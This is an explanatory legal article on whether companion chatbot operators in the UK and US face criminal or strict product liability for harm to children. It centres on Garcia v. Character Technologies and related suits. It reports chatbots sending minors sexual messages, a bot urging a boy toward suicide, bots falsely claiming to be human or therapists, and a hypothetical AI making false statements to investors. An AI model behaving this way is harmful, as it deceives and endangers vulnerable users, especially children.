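# Strict Liability and Corporate Crime for Chatbot Harms to Children in the UK and the US

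## Why a harmful chatbot message may have no one to answer for it

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. A companion chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and some users talk to one for weeks or months. When such a program sends harmful material to a child, the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to the public, may face criminal punishment, have to pay compensation, or neither. Judges and legislators in the UK and the US made much of the relevant law before chatbots existed. They made it for people, who choose their words, and for companies, which act through people.

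An invented case, the test scenario, makes the difficulty concrete. A 13-year-old opens an account with a companion chatbot. Over several weeks the bot sends the child sexual messages and instructions for self-harm, and no employee of the operator reads any of them. The facts come in three versions:

- In the no-knowledge version, nobody at the operator knew that the bot might do this.
- In the known-risk version, the head of product had seen test results that showed the risk, and released the bot anyway.
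- In the death version, the child dies by suicide, as did the boy whose mother brought the American lawsuit *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The operator may or may not have known of the risk.

Many UK children use chatbots, but far fewer say they use them for company. Ofcom, the UK's communications and online safety regulator, surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. Its *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that about eight in ten children use chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) gives the exact figure as 81% of the children who go online, over the previous six months. (Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the age band for that figure as 11 to 17.) Of the children who used chatbots,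 53% did so for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. The latter group is roughly 7% of all the children online. A Bangla-language news report, bdnews24.com's *Teenagers Now Rely on AI Chatbots to Make Decisions* (2026, title translated), says that 35% of the child users talked to a chatbot daily and that just over a third of those aged 13 to 17 had role-played with one. The survey measured reported use, not harm. The 9% may also miss some of the children who matter here, since a child who asks a homework bot for advice about a lost friend might not call that company.

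### How a reply comes about

Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train the model on enormous amounts of text, using an automatic procedure that adjusts the numbers until the function predicts text well. To write a reply, the program takes the conversation and any standing instructions from the operator, such as to play a character. It calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No person writes the reply, and no one approves it before it is sent unless the operator has built in such a check.

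The program usually picks each word partly by chance, which is why the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose it has a 90% chance of picking the most likely word at each step. Over a reply of 50 words, the chance that it picks the most likely word every time is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half of one per cent. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for American practitioners, notes that, as a result, nobody can count on reproducing a particular output. An investigator who retypes the child's messages may well get a harmless reply.

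Humans still make many choices around the model. They select the training text, write the bot's persona, set the filters, decide how strictly to check ages and fix the release date. These people often work for different companies. The developer trains the underlying model. The operator offers the chatbot to the public, whether or not it also built the model. The user is the person typing, here the child. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reform for England and Wales, describes longer chains in which separate firms collect data, adapt the model and write the surrounding software. In such a chain, an operator can have the power to switch off its chatbot but have had little say in how the developer trained the model.

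When a criminal uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent email, the user is the obvious suspect. In the test scenario, the user is the victim, so any suspect must be among those who developed or supplied the chatbot.

### Conduct, mental element and strict liability

A crime normally requires both conduct and a mental element. The conduct (*actus reus*) is what the defendant did or failed to do, together with any result the offence specifies, such as a death. The mental element (*mens rea*) is the required state of mind or degree of fault. A person acts with intention when they aim at a result, and with knowledge when they are aware of the relevant facts. Recklessness usually means seeing a risk and unreasonably taking it. Negligence, by contrast, means falling below the standard of a reasonable person, whatever the defendant was thinking.

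In a criminal case, a prosecutor, usually acting for the state, must prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction brings punishment. In a civil case, the injured person or their family sues for compensation and need only show that their account is probably true. The usual civil claim is negligence, which requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and reasonably foreseeable harm caused by the breach.

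A negligence claim can fail even when the injury is plain. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. Its makers had tested it thoroughly and followed every applicable standard. The harm was arguably foreseeable, because any machine that moves around an infant might hurt it. But if the makers took all reasonable precautions, they breached no duty and are not liable. A careful chatbot operator in the no-knowledge version could argue the same.

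The law usually gets around this problem with strict liability, which can refer to either a type of crime or a civil duty. A strict liability offence is a crime that needs no proof of a mental element for at least one part of the prohibited conduct. Speeding is an everyday example, since a driver with a faulty speedometer is still guilty. Strict product liability is a civil duty to compensate for harm caused by a defective product, without proof of negligence. The Law Commission explains that one of its purposes is to put responsibility on those in a supply chain who are best able to reduce the harm and insure against it.

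### Whose mind counts as the company's

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sue and stand trial, but it has no thoughts of its own. To prove that a company committed an offence with a mental element, a prosecutor generally has to find a human being whose state of mind the law treats as the company's. Lawyers call this attribution. A chatbot can't fill that role, because AI systems have no legal personality and nobody can sue or prosecute them. Whatever the software may have "known" about a child's age matters only as evidence of what a human knew.

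A few offences, such as corporate manslaughter, depend on how badly an organisation managed an activity. Otherwise, prosecuting a chatbot's operator requires either an offence with no mental element or a human with a guilty mind, whose state of mind must usually also count as the company's. Some newer offences, such as failure to prevent fraud, remove that last requirement, but a human must still have committed the underlying crime.

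The Law Commission gives an example in which a prosecutor may be unable to prove either knowledge or recklessness. Under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, it is a crime to make a false statement, knowingly or recklessly, to induce someone into certain investment agreements. In the example, a company lets an AI system write and send all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements win more agreements, so it makes them, and no human checks. To prove knowledge, a prosecutor would have to show that the company knew of statements that nobody there had read. Proving recklessness would mean showing that the company was aware of the risk of false statements and took it unreasonably, but the risk may have looked remote after testing. If the prosecutor can prove neither, there is no crime, even though investors lost money to false statements. The Commission also has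 to assume that the company "made" the statements, which is itself open to argument when a machine sends them.

A prosecution fails at the same point in the no-knowledge version of the test scenario. Nobody knew of the harm or saw a risk of it, so there is no guilty mind to attribute to the company.

The known-risk version is more promising for a prosecutor, but it still presents difficulties. If tests produced harmful messages in one conversation in 10,000, and the operator expects a million conversations with children, the head of product can expect about a hundred harmful conversations. That is strong evidence of recklessness, but it is not knowledge of a particular message to a particular child, which some offences may require. The prosecutor must also show that the head of product's state of mind can be attributed to the company. English and American courts apply different rules on how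 senior a person must be for this.

American cases suggest that criminal liability depends mostly on whether the defendant knew of a specific danger, though even that knowledge may not be enough for a conviction. Just Security recounts how Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives knew of the design flaw and chose to save money. The jury acquitted. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the distracted backup driver instead. By contrast, Marjorie Knoller had ignored repeated warnings about two aggressive dogs before they killed a neighbour in San Francisco, and a California jury convicted her of crimes including involuntary manslaughter. Knoller had heard the warnings herself. In a company, a tester may receive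 the warning while an executive makes the decision, and a court has to connect the two. The Tempe case points to a further problem, because prosecutors there could charge the backup driver, and a companion chatbot has no one in that role.

Treating the operator as an accomplice does not help much. An accomplice in American law must normally intend the crime to succeed, and an operator that sells companionship to millions of people will say it had no such intent. More basically, an accomplice must assist another person, and the only other person in the conversation is the child.

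If the child dies, causation is a further problem. A claimant or prosecutor must generally show that the child would not have died but for something the operator did or failed to do, and that the death was a reasonably foreseeable result. Since even experts often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, the operator may argue that the output was unforeseeable, or that it broke the chain of causation between the company's conduct and the death. The Law Commission notes the difficulty with that defence in negligence: "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected." An operator that knows its product is unpredictable is badly placed to argue that it could not have foreseen a harmful output.

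### Two descriptions of the gap

On 18 March 2026, Baroness Kidron, a non-party member of the House of Lords, moved amendments to create chatbot offences. She told the House that the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person, so "there is no perpetrator to pursue" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*).

The Law Commission had described the problem more cautiously the year before. It wrote that autonomous AI may, but need not, create "liability gaps", in which no person or company is liable for harm that an AI system causes. Just Security calls much the same thing an accountability gap, which is the better term here because it covers punishment as well as compensation. Not every gap is a defect, since the law already leaves many harms with no one liable. This one is a defect if leaving it open defeats the purposes of civil or criminal liability.

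Kidron's version is right about the chatbot but too hasty about the company that operates it. The company is identifiable and has assets, and police can investigate it, but it may not meet the elements of any offence.

Some lawyers doubt that the gap amounts to much. Matthew Lavy led the drafting of a statement on AI harms for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that sets out how English private law applies to new technology. He told the Law Gazette that in practice there is "someone who has decided to deploy AI for the purpose", and the law of negligence can apply to that decision. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the taskforce accepts that an AI system cannot itself be responsible, but holds that people and businesses can be liable in a range of contexts. This helps a family seeking compensation from a careless operator more than it helps a prosecutor, because deciding to release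 a chatbot is not the same as knowing what it will write to a 13-year-old. On the criminal side, the Law Commission cites one academic, M. Dsouza, who thinks existing criminal law can cope with AI at least in the medium term. Whether it can cope with harm to a child from a companion chatbot depends on the offence.

### Four questions to ask of any law

Four questions show whether a given law reaches the operator in the test scenario.

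1. Does it cover chatbot output? Many statutes apply only to certain services, articles or products. The Online Safety Act, the UK statute of 2023 that Ofcom enforces, covers a chatbot only if the bot meets the definition of a listed type of service or forms part of one, according to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*. Two bots could send a child the same message and only one of them fall under the Act.
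2. Whose fault must be shown? The answer may be nobody's, the organisation's, or that of a particular human whose mind counts as the company's. The no-knowledge and known-risk versions usually part ways here.
3. What defence is there? A strict liability offence that excuses a company for taking all reasonable precautions is, in practice, close to a negligence offence in which the defendant has to prove its own care. For an operator that knew nothing, its testing records and filters could then decide the case.
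4. Who can enforce it? Some laws belong to police and prosecutors, some to a regulator, and some to the injured family. Kidron complained in the same speech that the regulator has no duty to deal with individual complaints. A family that sues for itself may need costly experts to explain what the model did, and the operator or developer may hold the necessary data as a trade secret.

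## Garcia v. Character Technologies and strict product liability in the US

A family that sues a chatbot's operator in the US does not need to prove a guilty mind or, under strict product liability, carelessness. The best-known attempt to use strict product liability this way is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia filed in a Florida federal court in October 2024, eight months after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III.

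### What Garcia alleged

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida took the facts in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) from Garcia's complaint, and no court ever tested them. Character Technologies ran Character.AI, an app on which users chat with "Characters" that imitate celebrities, fictional people or professionals. Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages 12 and over.

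Setzer downloaded it in April 2023 and talked mostly to bots that played figures from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations became sexual. Within months he had quit his school basketball team, and he wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the bot that played Daenerys Targaryen. A therapist who knew nothing of the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. His parents took his phone away on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys bot what it would think if he came home to it right now. The bot urged him to, and he died by suicide shortly afterwards. (The order misprints the year as 2025. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) has the correct date.)

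Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had built a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google, which declined to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and started the company. In August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model, and Google rehired both men. Garcia alleged that they had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules.

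Garcia sued for strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She also sued under Florida's law on deceptive trade practices because some bots insisted that they were real people or licensed therapists.

### What makes a product defective

Product liability in the US is mostly state law, so the details vary. Many states, including Florida, start from section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of case law by the American Law Institute. Under that section, a business that sells a defective and unreasonably dangerous product must pay for the physical harm it causes, even if the business took all possible care. The claimant has to show that the thing is a product, that it was defective when it left the seller, and that the defect caused the injury. In the test scenario, a child's injury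 or death is physical harm, but a child who is only distressed by the messages may not be able to use the rule.

A product may be defective because of a fault in one unit, the design of every unit, or inadequate warnings. Chatbot suits mostly concern design and warnings, and American courts have two main tests for defective design.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect in any foreseeable use. A parent who installs an app rated for 12-year-olds does not expect it to talk about sex with the child, and a jury can conclude this without hearing from an engineer. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the claimants in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California case, plead this test. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court confined the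 test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe the product should be. An operator could argue that chatbots are too new for anyone to have settled expectations of their safety.

The risk-utility test weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits and against the cost of a safer one. Take the earlier figure of 100 harmful conversations in a million, and suppose that a filter costing one cent per conversation would stop 90 of them. The operator would pay $10,000 in all, or about $111 for each harmful conversation it prevented. Unless the filter also spoiled a great many harmless conversations, a jury would probably call the design without it defective. (The numbers are invented. In a real case, experts for each side would dispute all of them.)

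The burden of proof also varies by state. Many states that use the risk-utility test require the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court held that once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectation test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and refused to require claimants to prove an alternative design.

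Weighing risks against precautions closely resembles negligence, but the jury judges the design rather than the people who chose it, so an operator that behaved reasonably can still lose. This makes the claim attractive to a family in the no-knowledge version, though less so in states that count only foreseeable risks against the design.

Failure to warn is a less strict form of strict liability. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), California's Supreme Court limited it to dangers that the maker knew of or could have known of, given the science of the time. In the known-risk version, the head of product's test results would meet this requirement. The family must also show that a warning would have prevented the harm. Garcia said that she would have kept her son off the app had she known of its dangers, and Conway accepted this as enough for the claim to proceed. In *Addiction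 Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether a parent who never used the app would have seen a warning in it. A notice on the sign-up screen does little good if a 13-year-old taps past it, but a parent might see one in the app store or in an email.

A maker's knowledge can still affect the amount of damages. Rinkerman (2026) notes in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* that American courts have awarded punitive damages, on top of compensation, where a maker knew of a danger and did not warn of it.

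### The order of 21 May 2025

The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that Character.AI was a service and not a product, and that the constitutional guarantee of free speech in the First Amendment barred every claim.

Section 402A does not define a product. Its examples include cars, water heaters and chairs, and American courts generally refuse to extend the list to words, images or ideas. Conway cited *Wilson v. Midway Games*, in which a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. The claim failed because the harm came from what the game expressed. In *Brookes v. Lyft*, however, a Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product. The claimant, whom a Lyft driver had hit, blamed the app for distracting the driver, not for any idea it expressed.

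Garcia's complaint had elements of both cases. She objected to what the bots wrote about sex and suicide. She also objected that the company did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report or exclude indecent content, and programmed its bots with human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway held that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". The app was therefore a product to the extent that the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

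Google said that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Under Florida law, however, the maker of a component is liable if the component is itself defective and causes the harm, or if the maker takes a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration makes the product defective. Conway said that publishing technology which Character Technologies then copied would not have been enough. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and supplied specialised computing without which the app could not exist. If true, that made Google a component maker. Goldman worries that any developer that lets others build on its model could now be strictly liable for whatever they build. The order relies on Google's unusually close involvement, so it does not go that far, but a developer that helps an operator adapt a model for a companion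 bot has some reason for concern.

Conway also let Garcia proceed with the claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Unlike strict liability, that claim requires actual knowledge. Garcia relied on internal reports in which Google's researchers described the dangers of its models.

On free speech, Conway allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, but found that it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Barrett had suggested that an algorithm expresses a person's choice when it carries out that person's decision to remove certain posts, but that it might not if the owners leave the decision to an AI system. Conway thought that Character.AI's output looked more like the second case, and said that she was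 "not prepared" to call it speech at that stage. The lack of a human author makes it very hard for a prosecutor to find a guilty mind, but here it weakened the company's defence. Goldman finds the reasoning baffling. He thinks that words strung together are plainly speech and that the real question is who the speaker is.

The negligence claims survived too. Florida law does not generally hold one person liable for another's suicide, but it imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it. Conway held that Garcia's allegations met this test. She also allowed a claim based on a criminal statute that forbids intentionally simulating sexual activity live online for a viewer under 16. A civil claimant can sometimes use the breach of such a statute as proof of negligence. Goldman asks how the company could have had the mental state the statute requires. Conway did not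 reach that question because neither side had properly argued whether the chats counted as simulated sex.

She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts allow that claim only for outrageous conduct, which usually means offensive physical contact. The conduct must also be aimed at the claimant, or at a close relative in the claimant's presence, and Garcia was not present. Parents in the test scenario who learned of the messages afterwards would fail for the same reason.

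### Is a sexual message to a child content or design?

On Conway's reasoning, strict product liability does not apply if the parents in the test scenario complain that the messages were sexual, because that is a complaint about content. They could instead complain that the operator had no age check and so let a child into a conversation fit only for adults. An adult who had asked for the same message would have no grounds to sue. The problem is that the message reached a child, which looks like a design fault.

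But an age check helps only if the operator acts on the result. Character.AI was rated for ages 12 and up, so even a perfect check would have let Setzer in. Parents whose children meet the minimum age have to argue for an age check plus a restricted mode for children, which needs a filter.

Filters are harder to classify. Engineers can install, test and remove a filter like any other software component, but a jury can't find one defective without judging content, because it has to decide which messages the filter should have stopped. This problem is clearer with the self-harm instructions, which endanger adults too, so the parents can't argue that the reader's age was the only thing wrong with them. The parents would do better to point to features that carry no particular message, such as a bot that insists it is human, or the lack of a way to bring in a person when a user seems to be in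 danger.

Goldman thinks the distinction is "illusory", since one cannot discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He argues that design choices are themselves expression and that the First Amendment should protect them as it protects the text. He would also confine product liability to physical goods. Finally, he argues that the government cannot force an online service to check ages, so the lack of an age check can never be a defect.

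Later law has weakened his point about age checks more than his other points. In June 2025, a month after Conway's order, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors (*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*). The decision concerns sexual material, so it helps a family more with the sexual messages than with the self-harm instructions. It does not require general chatbots to check ages, but the argument that the Constitution forbids all such requirements is no longer tenable.

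It is also unsettled whether only physical goods can be products. Conway noted that the later Restatement (Third) covers electricity when its distribution is similar enough to that of ordinary goods, and that Florida's courts ask whether a new use of strict liability would serve the rule's purpose. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes Garcia as an extension of the design-focused reasoning that courts had already applied to social media.

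Garcia's own lawyers take the position furthest from Goldman's. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) describes the core issue as whether the language model itself is a defective product. On that view, a harmful message is evidence of a defect in the model. Goldman could answer that the message may also be constitutionally protected speech.

He is right that Conway's test is too loose. Every harmful message on any app is "only possible" because of how someone built the app, so almost any complaint about content would count as one about design. A narrower test would be whether the proposed fix works without anyone having to decide which ideas are harmful. An age check that keeps children out of an adult service would pass, as would a rule that a bot must not claim to be human. A self-harm filter would fail, so a family whose claim relies on one will probably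 have to win the free speech argument as well.

### What the order settled, and how the case ended

On a motion to dismiss, the judge hears no evidence. She assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides whether they support a plausible legal claim. Conway decided that a chatbot app could be a product under Florida law for some purposes. She did not decide whether Character.AI was defective, whether it caused Setzer's death, or whether its output was protected speech. Later evidence could have affected the case. For example, Goldman mentions that Google might have shown that it or the company had fixed the problems its staff raised in 2021.

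Other courts can follow the order but do not have to, because it comes from a federal trial judge. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, explains that a defendant that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court has no automatic right to an immediate appeal. The defendants asked for permission to appeal, and Conway refused in July 2025. On 7 January 2026 the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms, according to Rinkerman. The case therefore produced no verdict or appeal ruling, but lawyers on both sides of later cases now cite the order.

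### Raine and the other suits against OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI* may produce the ruling that *Garcia* did not. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, according to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*. His parents sued in San Francisco in August 2025. Their amended complaint brings strict liability and negligence claims for both design defect and failure to warn.

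OpenAI responded that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT caused his death (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). Misuse is an established defence in product cases, but it is weak when the maker could have foreseen the misuse. A company with hundreds of millions of users can expect some of them to bring up suicide.

Proving a safer alternative design may be a more serious obstacle for the Raines. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) doubts that chatbots fit the usual analysis, because no particular piece of programming produces a particular reply. It cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. But a safer design need not involve changing the model. According to Bloomberg Government's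 *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines allege that OpenAI already had technology to block users seeking copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If they can prove that, they have an alternative design based on technology the company already used for another purpose. The dispute would then mostly be about how many harmless conversations the blocking would cut off.

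On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated Raine with eleven other suits, over the Raines' objection (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). He also stopped all further challenges to the complaints until a judge was assigned to the group, which postponed the question of whether ChatGPT is a product. In May, National Law Review still listed that question among the issues to be addressed, and noted that OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service".

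Most of the people in these cases are adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts two minors, Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, among the eight cases that the original request discussed. Adults cannot base a claim on a missing age check, so their claims will depend on how ChatGPT talks to people and what it fails to block, where design is hardest to separate from content. A ruling in their favour would help the family in the test scenario more than Garcia does, and a ruling against them might leave the age check as the family's best argument.

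Two federal suits against OpenAI concern violence by adults. In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to halt the case in favour of a related one in state court. His ruling addressed the overlap between the two suits, not product liability (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In *Joshi v. OpenAI*, the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University claims that ChatGPT is a defective product that helped the gunman plan. OpenAI asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman intended (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied in October that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her claims.

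Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify them as products and let individuals sue their developers in federal court. According to Rinkerman, a plaintiff suing over a product's design would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is the ordinary negligence standard. A separate claim, for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", comes closer to strict liability and would be the useful claim in the no-knowledge version.

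### Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot

Even a strong product claim fails if the operator is immune. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, no provider of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". This is why a person defamed on Facebook can sue the author of the post but not Facebook's owner, Meta. Conway does not discuss Section 230 in her order.

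The argument against immunity for chatbots is that the operator's own system composed the message, so there is no other provider. Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. In *Roommates.com*, a federal appeals court held that a website loses its protection when it materially contributes to unlawful content, in that case by making users answer discriminatory questions. A chatbot that writes whole sentences contributes far more than a website that offers drop-down menus. Reason reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that it does not cover chatbot makers.

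Operators could counter, as the law firm Houston Harbaugh sets out, that a chatbot works like a search engine or a summarising tool because it draws on a vast store of text that other people wrote. This argument is plausible when a bot quotes a web page, but much less so when a bot playing a girlfriend tells a child to come home to her, because no third party wrote that message.

Court rulings so far have tended to reject Section 230 immunity, but few of them concern chatbots. In February 2026, Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* reported that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative AI. In *Bouck v. Meta*, victims of a scam sued over advertisements that Meta's AI tools had helped to write. A California federal court held that text and images chosen entirely by the tool could plausibly be Meta's own creation, a holding that Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call unprecedented.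 This was also a ruling on a motion to dismiss, and it binds no other court. By contrast, a New York appeals court considered a related question in *Patterson v. Meta* and held that Section 230 protects the algorithms that recommend other people's posts.

Courts have also allowed claims about chatbot text to proceed without any theory of product design. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, who says that Google's chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault. According to Claims Journal (2026), the judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left new questions about AI for later. Defamation law has always dealt with words, so the decision does little to show that a chatbot is a product.

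An operator may have its strongest case for immunity when a user designed the bot. On Character.AI, a user could write a name, a description and a definition for a Character and share it with others. If a stranger had written the persona that sent the child sexual messages, the operator could argue that the stranger supplied the harmful part. Garcia anticipated a similar argument in her complaint, alleging that custom Characters still relied mainly on the company's programming and training data. A family in such a case would need to see both the persona's text and how the model behaves without it, and the operator holds the records of both.

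## The UK Consumer Protection Act 1987 and whether a chatbot is a product

In Great Britain, strict product liability comes mainly from Part 1 of the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*, which Parliament passed to implement a 1985 European directive. A family suing under it need not prove negligence but must show that the chatbot is a product. The prevailing view among British lawyers is that a chatbot on a phone or website is not one. The *Garcia* order treated an app as a product for some purposes, but it interprets Florida law and has no force in England.

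### How the Act works

Under section 1, "product" means "any goods or electricity", including a component of something else. Section 2 makes the producer liable for damage that a defect wholly or partly causes. The producer is normally the manufacturer, but a business that puts its own brand on a product, or imports it into the UK to sell, is liable in the same way. A shop is liable only if the injured person asks who the producer is and the shop fails to name either the producer or its own supplier. If several businesses are liable, the injured person can recover the whole sum from any of them.

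If a chatbot were a product, an operator that offered one under its own name would almost certainly be liable, even if another company had built the model. The model's developer might also be liable, as the maker of a component, but it would have a defence if it could show that the defect was wholly due to the design of the finished bot, such as a persona the operator wrote to flirt with users. Terms of service would not protect either company, because section 7 overrides any contract term or notice that excludes liability.

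A product is defective under section 3 if its safety "is not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". Under section 5, a claimant can recover only for death, personal injury, and loss of or damage to private property worth more than £275. The section 4 defence that matters most here is the development-risks defence, which protects a producer if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time would not have allowed producers of similar products to discover the defect.

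A claimant generally has three years to sue, counted from the injury or from when they could reasonably have known they had a claim. For a child, the three years start at 18, so the 13-year-old in the test scenario could sue until 21. A long-stop also ends every claim ten years after the producer supplied the product, whatever the claimant's age. The date of supply is usually clear for a product like a kettle, but an operator may update its chatbot every few weeks, and it is unsettled whether an update starts a new ten years.

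### Whether software is "goods"

The Act's definition of goods mentions growing crops, ships and aircraft but not software. Judges have had to interpret "goods" in other statutes, with awkward results.

In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), the computer company ICL supplied a council with a program for administering a local tax. An error in the program overstated the number of taxpayers, so the council set the tax too low. Sir Iain Glidewell, in the Court of Appeal, said that a disk carrying a program is goods but the program itself is not. An ICL employee had loaded the program and taken the disk away, so the council had received no goods. The council still won, because the court read into the contract a promise that the program would be reasonably fit for its purpose. Glidewell's remark was not necessary to the decision, so it does not bind later courts, but lawyers still cite it.

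In *Computer Associates v Software Incubator*, an agent who had promoted downloadable software claimed compensation under regulations that protect people who sell goods for others. In 2018 the Court of Appeal held that goods had to be tangible. The Supreme Court then referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2021 that downloaded software could be goods under those regulations if the customer paid for it and received a permanent licence.

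Even the EU court's reading would do little to help the family in the test scenario. A chatbot's user typically pays a monthly fee or nothing, and may use the bot only for as long as the operator allows. The model stays on the operator's servers, and the child downloads only a small app that sends and displays text. A court could therefore accept that downloaded software is goods and still find that the operator never supplied the part that caused the harm.

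The family's best answer is that section 1 requires courts to interpret Part 1 in line with the 1985 directive. The directive covered "all movables", which the European Commission said in 1988 included software. But both the directive and the Act name electricity separately, which suggests that their drafters thought intangible things were covered only if listed.

Official and professional opinion, which does not bind the courts, is mostly against the family. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) ask whether the definition should be "widened to include software" supplied by download, which implies that the definition probably does not cover such software now. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that the Act typically applies only where AI is embedded in a tangible product.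 Commenting on the taskforce's draft in *UKJT consultation*, the law firm CMS said the Act does not cover chatbots built on language models.

If they are right, a company whose chatbot teaches a child to self-harm is strictly liable if the chatbot is inside a teddy bear, but not if it is offered through an app. There is no obvious safety reason for the difference. The rest of Part 1 therefore matters today for talking toys, and will matter for apps if a court or Parliament brings them within the Act.

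### What safety the public is entitled to expect

English judges ask what safety the public is entitled to expect, which may be more or less than people actually expect. They have disagreed about what to take into account.

In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The blood service knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for much of the period it had no test to show which. Mr Justice Burton held that the blood was defective. He refused to consider whether the service could have avoided the infections, because that would have made the case about negligence again. He also distinguished standard products, which are as the producer intended, from non-standard ones, such as an infected bag of blood.

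Mr Justice Hickinbottom took a looser approach in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), about an artificial hip that broke three years after surgeons fitted it. He thought Burton's two categories unhelpful and held that a court could consider any relevant circumstance, including a product's benefits, the practicality of a safer design, and whether the product met official standards. The claimant lost. The claimant in *Hastings v Finsbury* (2022), a Scottish case about a metal-on-metal hip, also lost because the Supreme Court agreed that the statistics did not show that this kind of hip failed more often than conventional ones.

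A chatbot is more like a type of hip implant with a known failure rate than like the blood. Suppliers of both blood and chatbots know that a small proportion of bags or conversations will do harm, but not which ones. However, each bag of blood is a separate product, whereas all of a chatbot's users talk to the same model. If the model sends harmful messages in one conversation in 10,000, every user faces that risk, and a court would have to decide whether the rate was acceptable.

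In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc, a law professor at Maastricht University, argues that the defect test is poorly suited to products with AI components because they have "behavior", while the test was made for things in a fixed condition. The law has standards of behaviour for people and companies, but none for products.

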